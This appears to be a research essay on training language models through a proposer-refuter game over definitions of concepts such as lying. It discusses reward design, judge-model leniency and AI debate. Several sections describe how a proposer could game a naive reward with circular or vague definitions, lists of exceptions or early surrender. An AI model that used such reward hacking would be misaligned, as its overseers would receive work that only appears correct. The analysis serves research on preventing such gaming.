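Exception-barring accepts the counterexample and excludes it by name. In the next instalment of Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil excludes polyhedra with cavities, then those with tunnels, then those with "multiple structure". The teacher objects that each exclusion deals only with the latest counterexample, so nothing shows that the list is complete. It is in fact incomplete, since a small cube standing on a larger one has none of the excluded features but gives $16 - 24 + 11 = 3$ instead of 2. The pupil also tries restricting the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The teacher replies that this may give up too much, since the formula also holds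 for many solids that are not convex. A proposer could retreat in the same way by defining lying as knowingly making a false statement under oath. That definition would include few cases that aren't lies, but it would miss most lies.

Reinterpreting a term is harder to spot. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) distinguishes monster-barring, which redefines the main concept, from monster-adjustment, which redefines a word used in defining it, such as "face". One star-shaped solid gives $12 - 30 + 12 = -6$ if its faces are counted as stars. If the same surface is counted as 60 triangles, the result is $32 - 90 + 60 = 2$, and the solid is no longer a counterexample. Either way, the wording of the claim stays the same while its meaning changes. The next refuter would see only the wording, so a proposer that needs a special sense of a word such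 as "say" should have to write that sense into the definition.

Lakatos's teacher prefers lemma-incorporation, which uses the proof to find out what went wrong. The teacher's proof of Euler's formula begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. The picture frame can't be stretched flat, so the proof fails at that step. The teacher makes the step a condition, claiming the formula only for "simple" polyhedra, which can be flattened after a face is removed. Unlike an exception for tunnels, this condition has a reason, because the proof relies on it. It also excludes a cube with a cube-shaped cavity, which had needed its own exception.

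A definition of lying doesn't come with a proof. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, agrees with Lakatos that lemma-incorporation is the best response when there is a valuable conjecture to prove. But she finds that mathematicians often justify definitions in other ways, such as by showing that they capture an idea people already had, which is closer to what a definition of lying has to do. The nearest thing to a proof would be an explanation of why the definition's conditions make something a lie. Suppose the proposer explains that saying what you believe to be false is lying because listeners take you to vouch for what you say. The explanation fails for the actor, since nobody takes him to vouch for his lines, so the proposer can repair the definition by adding the condition that listeners take the speaker to vouch for what he says. A developer could require the proposer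 to submit such an explanation with every definition.

For moral principles, the proposer can also reply by accepting the unwelcome verdict, as absolutists do when they say that lying to the murderer is wrong. Unlike in monster-barring, the proposer agrees that the case falls under the principle. A proposer that could do this without penalty would never lose, so each accepted verdict should reduce its reward, and by more when the opposing intuition is strong. This requires someone to rate the strength of intuitions numerically.

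### The simplest reward, and how to beat it

The simplest reward gives the refuter a point for each successful attack and takes one from the proposer:

$$R_{\text{refuter}} = J(D,c), \qquad R_{\text{proposer}} = -J(D,c).$$

The proposer's best possible score is 0, and it can get there without learning anything about lying.

**Circular definitions.** "To lie is to tell a lie" agrees with the correct verdict in every possible case, so $J$ is always 0, but it is useless to anyone who wants to know what lying is. Lakatos has a pupil jokingly suggest a similar trick, defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which $V - E + F = 2$. Euler's formula would then be true by definition, and there would be nothing left to investigate. The mathematician Schläfli had in fact done something similar when he denied that the star-shaped solid was a genuine polyhedron because it does not satisfy the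 formula.

**Vague definitions.** "To lie is to be improperly untruthful" is hard to refute because "improperly" can be interpreted to fit any verdict. Vagueness can also protect a definition unintentionally. One of Drucker and Mahowald's definitions required neighbours to live in "close proximity", and the refuter described a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The human raters and the judge model rejected the counterexample because two miles can count as close in the countryside. That was reasonable, but the same reply would defend the definition against almost any distance.

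The proposer can answer each counterexample by adding an exception to its definition, as in "To lie is to say something you believe to be false, unless you are acting, joking, reading aloud, translating ..." The refuter then has to look further afield for the next counterexample. If the refuter runs out of ideas first, the proposer wins with a list of exceptions.

The proposer can also increase its reward by giving up. Suppose an episode has ten rounds with one attack each, the proposer loses one point for each successful attack, and each attack succeeds 30% of the time. A proposer that surrenders after the first round avoids an expected loss of $9 \times 0.3 = 2.7$ points. The developer can prevent this by counting a surrender as a loss in every remaining round. Another option is to ignore the running score and test only the final definition $D$ on a fresh set of attacks. The proposer's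 reward is then $-L(D)$, where $L(D)$ is the share of those attacks that succeed.

Something similar happened in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, where the purely competitive version sometimes degenerated into nonsense. With one scoring model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when that was clearly unhelpful. To prevent this, a frozen copy of the original model rated the quality of each exchange from 0 to 7, and the rating was added to both players' rewards. Training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The rating made almost no difference on the final benchmark, which used a different scoring model. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original when it trained with the rating and 40.1% when it trained without it. So the rating seems to matter mainly as protection against breakdown.

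### Banning circularity

The easiest correction is to reject any definition that contains the defined word. If the word is "lie", a program can search for "lie", "lying" and "liar". It would miss synonyms such as "to speak mendaciously", and longer circles in which lying is defined as deceptive speech and deception as what liars do. Catching those requires a judge of meaning, who can make mistakes.

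A strict ban would also lose some good definitions. Carson defines lying in terms of guaranteeing that a statement is true. A critic might reject this as circular, arguing that nobody can understand such guarantees without already understanding honesty. The definition is still informative, because it explains why the actor is not lying.

### Testing on labelled cases

The developer can also collect cases $x_1, \dots, x_m$ with agreed verdicts $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and reward the proposer for the share that its definition gets right:

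$$R_{\text{proposer}} = -L(D) + \alpha\,\text{Acc}(D), \qquad \text{Acc}(D) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[D(x_i) = y_i].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy counts.

This works best if a separate model applies the definition without knowing which concept it defines. Given "to X is to do X", that model can only guess. "To X is to be improperly untruthful" would not help it much either, so the proposer loses points for vagueness. The test also discourages retreating to a narrow definition, since the definition that covers only statements under oath would misclassify every ordinary lie. The test set needs a reasonable balance of lies and other cases, because if only one case in ten is a lie, a definition under which nothing is a lie scores 90%.

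The main drawback is that people have to supply the verdicts. They also have to keep the cases secret, or the proposer could add an exception for each one. And requiring agreement on the verdicts excludes disputed cases. Lakatos's teacher tries to settle a quarrel over rival definitions of "polygon" by asking for a counterexample that satisfies both. The picture frame satisfies both, but the monster-barring pupil responds with another definition of "polyhedron" that excludes it. Similarly, a set of labelled cases would probably omit the cheating student, because philosophers disagree about him. If the developer includes him anyway, training will teach the proposer the developer's side of the argument.

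### Charging for length

Accuracy on hidden cases does some damage to lists of exceptions, because a list made to fit old attacks may fail on new cases. A penalty of $\lambda$ for each word attacks them directly:

$$R_{\text{proposer}} = -L(D) + \alpha\,\text{Acc}(D) - \lambda\,|D|,$$

where $|D|$ is the number of words in the definition.

Suppose an 11-word definition loses 2 of 8 attacks, while a 95-word list of exceptions loses none, and both are equally accurate on the labelled cases. The lengths are the average first and last ones in Drucker and Mahowald's 50-round chains, but the attack results are invented for illustration. Leaving out the equal accuracy terms, the short definition scores $-0.25 - 11\lambda$ and the list scores $-95\lambda$. The short one wins when

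$$-0.25 - 11\lambda > -95\lambda, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda > \frac{0.25}{84} \approx 0.003.$$

A penalty can also be too high. Add a one-word definition, "deceiving", with the same accuracy, and suppose that it loses 5 of the 8 attacks. The best score for each penalty is in bold:

| Penalty per word | 1 word, loses 5 of 8 | 11 words, loses 2 of 8 | 95 words, loses none |
|---|---|---|---|
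| 0.001 | −0.626 | −0.261 | **−0.095** |
| 0.01 | −0.635 | **−0.360** | −0.950 |
| 0.05 | **−0.675** | −0.800 | −4.750 |

With these invented numbers, the 11-word definition wins only if $\lambda$ is between about 0.003 and 0.0375. Eight attacks are far too few to estimate the lower limit precisely. If a definition loses 2 of 8 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true loss rate is about 3% to 65%. Even if the list's true loss rate is zero, the lower limit could be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.008.

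More attacks would narrow that range, but they would not show which value of $\lambda$ is right. At 0.003 per word, avoiding one lost attack in eight is worth about 42 extra words. A lawyer drafting a law against perjury might gladly add that many to close a loophole, while a philosopher who wants to understand lying might think the longer definition had missed the point. Drucker and Mahowald avoided choosing a value by having a model rate accuracy and conciseness separately, without combining the ratings into a reward.

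The people who will use the definition could set the length penalty $\lambda$, because they know what the definition is for. A developer without a particular use in mind could train several proposers with different penalties and keep the one whose definitions do best on labelled cases held out of training. The second method seems the better default because other people can check the reason for the chosen $\lambda$. But it justifies brevity only as far as brevity improves accuracy, so preferring the shorter of two definitions that do equally well on the held-out cases is a matter of taste or convenience. The result also depends on who labelled the cases.

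Counting words is also a crude way to measure complexity. "Unless you are on stage" is shorter than Carson's condition about guaranteeing the truth, but Carson's condition covers far more cases. A proposer can also shorten a definition by inventing technical terms, so the count should include the explanation of any special term. "Simple polyhedron" is two words, for example, but Lakatos's teacher needs a clause to explain "simple".

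### Rewarding attacks that succeed only sometimes

The corrections so far change the proposer's reward, but the refuter still earns most by winning every time, and if it does, the proposer learns nothing. The challenger in *Language Self-Play* has the same incentive, whereas the conjecturers in STP and SGS earn nothing for a problem the prover never solves.

To adapt the idea to definitions, the proposer could write $G$ different definitions of the same concept, and the adjudicator could test the refuter's case against all of them. If the case refutes a share $s$ of the definitions, the refuter could earn

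$$R_{\text{refuter}} = 4s(1-s).$$

This reward is 0 when the case refutes all or none of the definitions, and it is highest, at 1, when the case refutes half. The reward for a case that refutes two of eight definitions is $4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.75$. The proposer can then learn from how the surviving definitions differ from the refuted ones.

Testing eight definitions takes eight rulings instead of one, which is expensive if people do the judging. More seriously, the formula gives no reward for the most important counterexamples. If all eight definitions require an intention to deceive, and the adjudicator agrees with Carson, the cheating student refutes every one of them. The refuter then earns 0 despite finding a flaw in the whole approach. The developer could instead let the proposer attempt several repairs and reward the refuter when some succeed and others fail. The student would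 then count as a good case as soon as one repair handled it, but this would take even more rulings.

The formula also rewards the refuter for finding cases that the adjudicator is unsure about. Suppose the eight definitions all say the same thing in different words, and the adjudicator is so unsure about a case that it accepts the counterexample half the time. The refuter gets full marks, although the case has exposed no difference between the definitions. Over many episodes, it would learn to look for such cases. The developer could reduce this by asking for several rulings on the same definition and case and withholding the reward when they disagree, but that would also discard some hard cases worth arguing about.

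## What happens when language models play the game without training?

Drucker and Mahowald had existing models play the game on ordinary concepts without changing their weights, so their results show how models play before self-play training. The models found real flaws in the opening definitions. After that, they mostly made the definitions longer without making them more accurate.

### The concepts and the chains

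The experiment covered ten nouns, including "friend", "neighbour", "expert", "weed" and "sandwich", and ten verbs, including "to lie", "to know", "to forgive" and "to consent". The opening definitions were deliberately simple. A friend was defined as "a person you like who also likes you", and a game as an activity done for fun.

In the mixed chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took steps in random order. Drucker and Mahowald chose these models, which were not equally capable, to represent three developers. In the Opus chains, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, played both roles. These chains were shorter because Opus 4.5 was much more expensive to run. Half the chains of each kind were memoryless, and half kept the full history.

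Opus 4.5 also judged every counterexample from the Opus chains and a sample from the mixed chains, taken at 15 points along each mixed chain. The percentages below are the shares of judged counterexamples that it accepted as valid.

| | Mixed chains | Opus chains |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds per chain | 50 | 10 |
| Counterexamples judged | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Valid in round 1 | 48% | 69% |
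| Valid late in the chain | 9% (round 50) | 17–30% (rounds 6–10) |
| Valid overall | 21% | 36% |
| Valid in memoryless chains | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| Valid in chains with history | 16.7% | 35.0% |

The overall figures exaggerate Opus's advantage, because validity falls as a chain goes on and the mixed chains ran five times as long. Round 1 is a fairer comparison, since both groups attacked the same definitions. Opus still led there, although it was judging its own work.

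The 21% is also odd. The mixed chains were split equally between the two memory conditions, so the overall figure should lie between 16.7% and 18.0%. Drucker and Mahowald do not explain the difference.

The judge model also rated the definitions in the mixed chains on a scale of 1 to 5. Accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off. Conciseness fell steadily from 4.9 to 1.7, as the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The later definitions looked like lists, despite the instruction not to merely list exceptions.

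One probable cause is that the proposer had to answer bad objections as well as good ones. In the Opus chains, about 770 of the 1,200 repairs answered counterexamples that the judge model rejected. Adding a good adjudicator to the loop might improve the results.

It is more surprising that history doesn't help, since it should keep the players from repeating cases and undoing old repairs. But if most of the history is bad objections and the repairs made to satisfy them, the players may have little to learn from it.

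### What human raters thought

Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the memoryless Opus chains, without knowing which round each came from. On average they judged 32% valid. Opus accepted 60% of the same cases.

All five raters and Opus accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun", because he isn't having fun but poker is still a game. Opus counted children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a game, but four of the five raters did not.

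The five raters made 300 judgments in all and disagreed with Opus on 108 of them. In 96 of those, the rater rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted. The raters agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections but only 47% of its acceptances. A refuter rewarded by Opus would therefore earn many points for counterexamples that people would reject.

Drucker and Mahowald suggest treating the judge model's validity rates as upper limits on what people would accept. That is sensible for the early rounds but less certain for the late ones. Suppose the raters' habits carried over to the mixed chains, so that people would accept 47% of what Opus accepts and 10% of what it rejects. The share valid by human standards would then be

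$$0.48 \times 0.47 + 0.52 \times 0.10 \approx 28\%$$

in the first round and

$$0.09 \times 0.47 + 0.91 \times 0.10 \approx 13\%$$

in the last. The decline would still be there, but it would be much gentler than a fall from 48% to 9%. This is a rough calculation, because nobody rated any counterexamples from the mixed chains by hand.

Cooper and colleagues also found that the model-written critiques in their dataset, about half of the 951, were disproportionately weak. But they had selected many of these critiques because their best model judges disagreed about them, so the sample may make the models look worse than they are.

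### Did the definitions improve, or did the attacks get worse?

The share of valid counterexamples could fall because the definitions are improving, or because the refuter can no longer find the many flaws that remain. A perfect definition has no counterexamples, so a refuter that must produce one every round will fail every time.

The first few rounds look like real improvement. Early counterexamples exposed obvious gaps in the opening definitions, and rated accuracy rose as the share of valid counterexamples fell. In the Opus chains, that share dropped from 69% in the first round to between 42% and 50% in the next two.

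After that, improvement is a poor explanation. Rated accuracy in the mixed chains stayed level for more than forty rounds while validity kept falling. A model rated accuracy on a coarse scale, so it could have missed small gains. But Drucker and Mahowald suspect that models treat length as a sign of quality. If the judge model did so, its ratings should have risen as the definitions grew, but they stayed level.

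In a memoryless chain, the refuter is the same set of models with the same instructions in round 50 as in round 1, so it has not lost ability. Only the definition has changed. The refuter most likely does worse because a 95-word definition full of special cases is hard to attack. To find a real gap, it has to keep track of every clause, and it can easily propose a case that one of them already covers. The same definition may be no better than a shorter one at separating friends from acquaintances.

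Refutation is hard for models even when a flaw exists. Sinha et al. (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, gave models incorrect programs from coding competitions for which human experts had found counterexamples. The best models found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the programs, even though they could run code to check their attempts. Judging by their competition ratings, they could solve up to 48% of the same problems from scratch. Those models date from early 2025, but the result shows why a refuter's failure is weak evidence that a definition is sound.

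A direct test, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to give philosophers the definitions from rounds 3 and 50 in random order and count how many they can refute in, say, ten minutes each. If the late definitions survived much more often, that would suggest the extra 80 words or so had improved them.

### Conditions that come and go

To find out what the definitions were gaining and losing, Drucker and Mahowald used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to break them into conditions. For each concept, the model listed 12 to 16 conditions that appeared in the definitions. For lying, these included that the speaker believes the statement is false, that the speaker intends to deceive, and that the setting is one of assertion. The model then marked each condition as present or absent in each definition, counting it as present even if the definition required it only implicitly.

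They applied this method to the Opus chains. Some conditions were stable. Nearly every chain for "to forgive" kept the requirement that the forgiver give up resentment. Other conditions kept disappearing and returning. The condition that an expert must understand the principles of the subject, not just know a lot about it, came and went about four times per chain.

A proposer that adds a condition, drops it and adds it back is not making steady progress. Some of this movement could be measurement error, because it is often unclear whether a definition implicitly requires something. If the condition were present throughout and Claude 3.5 Sonnet randomly marked it wrongly 28% of the time, it would appear to change state four times in ten rounds. An error rate that high is conceivable for a condition as vague as "understands principles". Tagging errors are less likely to explain the whole difference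 between "expert" and "to forgive", but a second tagger would have helped to settle this.

### Easy and hard concepts

The refuter did much better on some concepts than on others. In the Opus chains, the judge model accepted 55% of the counterexamples for "neighbour", 52% for "to forgive", 48% for "weed" and 47% for "friend", but only 12% for "mistake", 15% for "to cheat", 22% for "to decide" and 23% for "expert". Each figure comes from 60 counterexamples, and the six chains for a concept usually gave similar results, so chance is unlikely to explain the extremes.

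The definitions that were easiest to attack were not always the least stable. The definition of "to forgive" was among the easiest to attack but kept its central condition, while the definition of "expert" was among the hardest and kept changing. More than three quarters of the repairs to "expert" answered counterexamples that the judge model had rejected, so much of the change may have been the proposer reacting to problems that weren't there.

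Drucker and Mahowald offer three possible explanations for the differences between concepts.

**Some concepts are harder to define than others.** This could explain why their definitions are unstable. Drucker and Mahowald think it could also explain why valid counterexamples are hard to write, but this argument is less clear, because if a concept is hard to define, each definition should leave more gaps for the refuter to find. Perhaps cases near the concept's boundary are so ambiguous that few count clearly against any definition.

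The definition can change a lot between rounds, so an objection to one version may not apply to the next. This may be why repairs fail to build on each other. These changes do not explain the low validity of the counterexamples, because the judge model compared each counterexample with the definition it was written to attack.

**Philosophers have written more about some concepts.** This could plausibly explain the results for lying, consent and knowledge, because a model that has read the large literature on them may be able to produce a decent definition from memory. It doesn't fit the extremes very well. Philosophers have also written a great deal about forgiveness, which was easy to attack, and rather less about what a mistake is, which was the hardest to attack.

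### Repeated revision in other subjects

Diminishing returns also occur outside philosophy. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models revise scientific ideas, programs and mathematical solutions over 12 turns. Each turn showed the model only its previous answer, as in a memoryless chain. Any gains for ideas and programs came early. Claude Sonnet 4's programs passed their tests up to 90% of the time on the first turn, but by the fourth turn the stronger models' pass rates had often fallen close to zero. Some of that drop may have happened because the models no longer had access to the original task, whereas a proposer is always given the concept it is defining.

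Mathematics was an exception. The small model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 6.9% correct to 40.5% over the 12 turns. It reached about 82% when told to elaborate on each step, compared with about 34% when told simply to improve the solution. Specific instructions also worked better than vague ones in the other subjects, at least for the quality they targeted. This is mildly encouraging for the game, because a valid counterexample is very specific feedback.

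Repeated rewriting does not always make text longer. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), models repeatedly refined their own documents with no counterexamples to answer. The changes quickly became smaller with each version, and the text became clearer and more concise. The documents and instructions differed from Drucker and Mahowald's, but the contrast suggests that the definitions in Drucker and Mahowald's work grew because each round brought another objection to accommodate.

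Adding a second model may not help much. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised answers to test questions up to five times. When a model revised its own answers, the benefit ended after the first pass. Revising another model's answers sometimes produced a larger first gain, but no lasting one, even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions. The paper recommends using the computing time for independent attempts or outside checks instead. In the game, that would mean writing ten counterexamples to one definition and repairing it only for the best one, rather than making ten repairs in a row.

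Another option is to let the players stop when they have nothing useful to add, but models are not good at judging when that is. On *RefineBench* (2025), which tests how well models refine their answers, most models stopped after three or four turns, although even the best model's final answers passed less than a third of the time.

### How far the results reach

The largest weakness is that a model produced nearly all the ratings. People checked 60 counterexamples, all from early rounds of the Opus chains, so the trends over 50 rounds depend entirely on Opus's judgment. The five human raters all came from the University of Texas at Austin, and two of them had designed the experiment.

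Also, no human group played the same game. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers do improve their analyses over time, as they have with causation, but those philosophers had decades and could ignore bad objections. People who had to repair a definition 50 times in a row, even when the objection was bad, might produce long lists too.

Newer models may play better. When Cooper and colleagues tested models on rating critiques, GPT-4o's error score was 0.146, not far from the 0.173 of random guessing, while GPT-5's was 0.080. Models that judge critiques better could well produce better counterexamples too. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, though, the stronger player also declined, but from a higher starting level.

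As of October 2026, there seems to be no replication and no later study in which models repair philosophical definitions over many rounds, although a limited search could have missed one.

### Keeping bad objections out

Some related systems repair definitions for practical purposes, with safeguards that Drucker and Mahowald's chains lacked. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) deals with the written definitions that people or models use to label text. After an error, a model writes one general "if ... then" rule and states when it does not apply. The rule must be worded abstractly, which discourages exceptions for a single case. When the model adds the rule to the guidelines, its prompt includes examples that were already labelled correctly, and it must not make changes that would reverse those labels. These examples work like the archive of old cases described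 in the previous section, but someone has to know the correct labels.

Other systems leave the decision to a person. In *Agile Deliberation* (2025), a model suggests refinements to a person's definition of a visual concept. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) gives the proposer's role to a human expert, while a language model looks for "tensions", sets of claims and denials that cannot reasonably be held together. The expert can withdraw a claim, refine it, or reject the objection, so a bad objection wastes one turn but leaves the expert's position unchanged.

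Allen tried the system on PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from. A single session identified tensions that matched design decisions PROV-O's developers had documented. That documentation is public, so it may have been in the model's training data. Allen also acknowledges that the expert's veto doesn't help with tensions the model fails to identify.

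## Who decides whether a counterexample succeeds?

Both players' rewards depend on $J(D,c)$, the ruling on whether case $c$ refutes definition $D$. To make that ruling, an adjudicator has to answer three questions:

- **The coherence question:** does the case make sense, with enough detail to judge it?
- **The definition question:** does the definition apply to the case?
- **The concept question:** does the concept apply to the case?

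An incoherent case refutes nothing. A coherent one succeeds when the definition applies and the concept doesn't, or the other way round. Write $S(c)$, $D(c)$ and $C(c)$ for the three answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

$$J(D,c) = S(c)\,\bigl|D(c) - C(c)\bigr|.$$

Small error rates on the definition question and the concept question combine into a larger error rate on $J$. If an adjudicator answers each question correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets $J$ right in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of coherent cases, because $J$ comes out right when both answers are right or both are wrong.

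### Where the disputes arise

An actor who says a line he believes to be false is a proposed counterexample to the definition "to lie is to say something you believe to be false". The case is coherent, and hardly anyone thinks the actor is lying. Any dispute is about whether the definition counts him as lying, because "say" is vague. The counterexample succeeds if "say" means uttering the words, and fails if it means asserting something.

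The case of the student who denies cheating to a dean who already knows he cheated is harder. The definition it challenges requires an intention to deceive, and the story stipulates that the student has none, so his denial does not meet the definition. Carson and his critics disagree about the concept question, whether the student is lying, and more detail about the exam or the dean would not settle it. Some philosophers reply that the student must intend to deceive someone. They are in effect raising the coherence question, because they doubt that anyone could be in the position the story describes.

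If the proposer switches to Carson's definition, people can also disagree about the definition question, because it is unclear whether the student vouches for his denial.

An adjudicator that returns only a 0 or a 1 doesn't show what caused the problem. It would be better to ask for all three answers, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is the word "say", the proposer can write the intended sense into the definition, but rewording won't help if people disagree about whether the student is lying.

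### The candidates

| Adjudicator | Questions it can settle | Cost | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer's own concession | All three, but with a stake in the result | Almost nothing | Denies good cases if conceding costs points, and accepts bad ones if it doesn't |
| A fixed judge model | All three | Low | Accepts too many counterexamples |
| A panel of models | All three | Several times that of one judge | Members share mistakes or give in to the majority |
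| Human experts | All three | Minutes of skilled work per case | Experts disagree with one another |
| A bank of labelled cases | Coherence and concept, for cases in the bank | High at first, then almost nothing | Has no verdict on a new case, and repeats the labellers' mistakes |
| A formalised definition | Definition | Someone must translate every definition and case | The translation can be wrong |
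| Two models arguing before a judge | Whatever the judge can settle | Several model calls per ruling | The judge favours a speaker, or sticks to its first opinion |

A formalised definition lets a program take over the definition question. The traditional definition of lying becomes roughly

$$D = \text{states}(p) \wedge \text{believes-false}(p) \wedge \text{intends-belief}(p),$$

where $p$ is the statement and $\wedge$ means "and". For the student, the three conditions have the values 1, 1 and 0, so $D = 0$. The program never overlooks a clause, which would be useful with a 95-word definition. But somebody has to enter that 0, and a philosopher who thinks the student hopes to deceive would enter a 1. Formalising the definition moves the vagueness into the description of the case. It doesn't help with the concept question at all.

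With a bank of labelled cases, by contrast, the refuter picks a case whose label people have already agreed on, so nobody has to rule on the concept again. Combined with a formalised definition, the bank would make the whole ruling mechanical, which is probably the closest the game could come to Lean. But the refuter could no longer invent cases. If nobody had thought of the bald-faced lie when compiling the bank, no refuter could raise it. Aggarwal and colleagues' skeptical agent had the same limitation, since it could only choose among surfaces that the researchers supplied.

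Letting the proposer decide whether to concede takes almost no extra work, but the value of a concession depends on how the proposer is rewarded. Drucker and Mahowald made their proposers repair the definition after every case, good or bad, so the proposers in effect conceded everything. A proposer that loses a point for each successful attack has an incentive not to concede, so if it concedes anyway, the case is probably good. The developer would learn very little from a denial. A developer could sensibly accept concessions and send only the contested cases to another adjudicator.

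Experts can handle contested cases, but slowly. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short philosophical text. At that pace, if a training run covered 1,000 definitions with eight attempted counterexamples each, one expert would need about 670 to 2,000 hours to make the 8,000 rulings. A panel of five would need five times as many expert-hours. A yes-or-no ruling may be quicker than a full rating, but the theorem provers described earlier made millions of attempts. People could set the standard and check samples, but a developer would almost certainly use a judge model for most rulings.

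### What a judge model would reward

Drucker and Mahowald's comparison of Opus 4.5 with five human raters, described in the previous section, shows what such a judge would reward. The table sorts the 300 pairs of judgments on 60 counterexamples by whether Opus and the rater each accepted the case.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts (reward 1) | 84 | 96 | 180 |
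| Opus rejects (reward 0) | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

If Opus's rulings determined the reward, 96 of the 180 rewards (53%) would go to counterexamples that a rater rejected. But a refuter would rarely miss a reward it deserved, since Opus accepted 84 of the 96 counterexamples that raters accepted (88%).

Whether this is good enough for training depends on how the errors arise. Let $p$ be the share of a refuter's attempts that raters would accept. If Opus kept accepting 88% of good attempts and 47% of bad ones ($96/204$), the refuter's average reward would be

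$$0.88\,p + 0.47\,(1-p) \approx 0.47 + 0.40\,p.$$

The reward still rises with $p$, so training would push in the right direction on average, but only weakly. A refuter that improved from $p = 0.32$ to $p = 0.42$ would gain only 0.04 in reward instead of 0.10, and a developer would need about six times as many attempts to detect the difference. A refuter that never produced a good counterexample would still earn 0.47. These figures are optimistic because they treat the errors as random. A refuter that learned which bad counterexamples Opus accepts could earn close to 1, a danger discussed in the next section.

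These rates apply only to the early rounds of the chains in which Opus played both roles. If Opus had kept accepting 47% of bad counterexamples and 88% of good ones, its overall acceptance rate could not have fallen below 47%, but in rounds 6 to 10 of these chains it accepted only 17% to 30%. So it must have begun to judge bad counterexamples differently, perhaps because the definitions had grown longer. Nobody has measured how often people would agree with its later rulings.

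The majority of raters' verdicts can also be worked out from the published agreement figures, because only one split of the 60 cases fits them. Most raters accepted 17 cases, and Opus accepted all 17, along with 19 that most raters rejected. So Opus's rejections seem much more reliable than its acceptances. A developer could have people check only the cases Opus accepts. In this sample, that would have given them 40% fewer cases to check without losing any that the majority accepted, although 17 cases are too few to show that such losses are rare.

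One of the largest mistakes that an older model, Claude Opus 4, made on Cooper and colleagues' critiques suggests why judges accept too many critiques. The text being criticized tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because a report of what someone believes is a factual claim, even if the belief is about morality. The moral claim is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true. Three human experts rated the objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Opus 4 rated it 0.9 and called it devastating. The objection resembles a good one, and Opus 4 accepted it without checking what the first premise claims.

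### Adding more judges

A panel of judges is a limited remedy if they are all copies of one model, because they are likely to share the same faults. Kenton and colleagues took eight votes from one judge model, and averaging them smoothed out random variation in its answers but could not have corrected a mistake that the judge made every time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of three and seven model judges on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. They told some judges in each panel something true about the topic and the others something false, so that a panel started at roughly 50% accuracy unless its members had other knowledge. All the judges read a debate between two models before deciding.

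Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that voted independently after the debate reached 53.8% accuracy. Forcing three copies to agree on an answer lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Having to agree lowered accuracy even on panels where most judges began with the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%. Using seven judges instead of three made no significant difference.

Mixing different models helped more than adding judges. After discussion, the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while that of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, and outnumbered judges with the false belief switched to it only 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Carro and colleagues planted the false beliefs, so judges that make their own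 mistakes might behave differently.

This favours separate votes from different models over a discussion among copies. The voting rule also matters for counterexamples. Opus's most common error is accepting bad counterexamples, and a majority vote among judges with the same bias would preserve it. Requiring every judge to accept would counteract that bias. If three judges each had Opus's early-round error rates and erred independently, all three would accept $0.875^3 = 67\%$ of good counterexamples and $0.47^3 = 10\%$ of bad ones. Since 32% of attempts are good, about three quarters of the rewards would then go to good counterexamples, compared with 47% for a single judge. Real models' mistakes are not independent, so the true gain would be smaller.

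### Two models arguing before a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The idea relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer.

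Recent results with human judges are encouraging. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Opus 4.5 debate each question, and judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group happened to start lower, which left more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%, but letting groups discuss the debate afterwards did not improve it. In an earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it slightly.

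Results with model judges were less consistent. When Carro and colleagues planted no beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is unlikely to be chance. In the COVID-19 work, model judges playing the part of particular people outperformed the human judges (78.5% against 70.1%).

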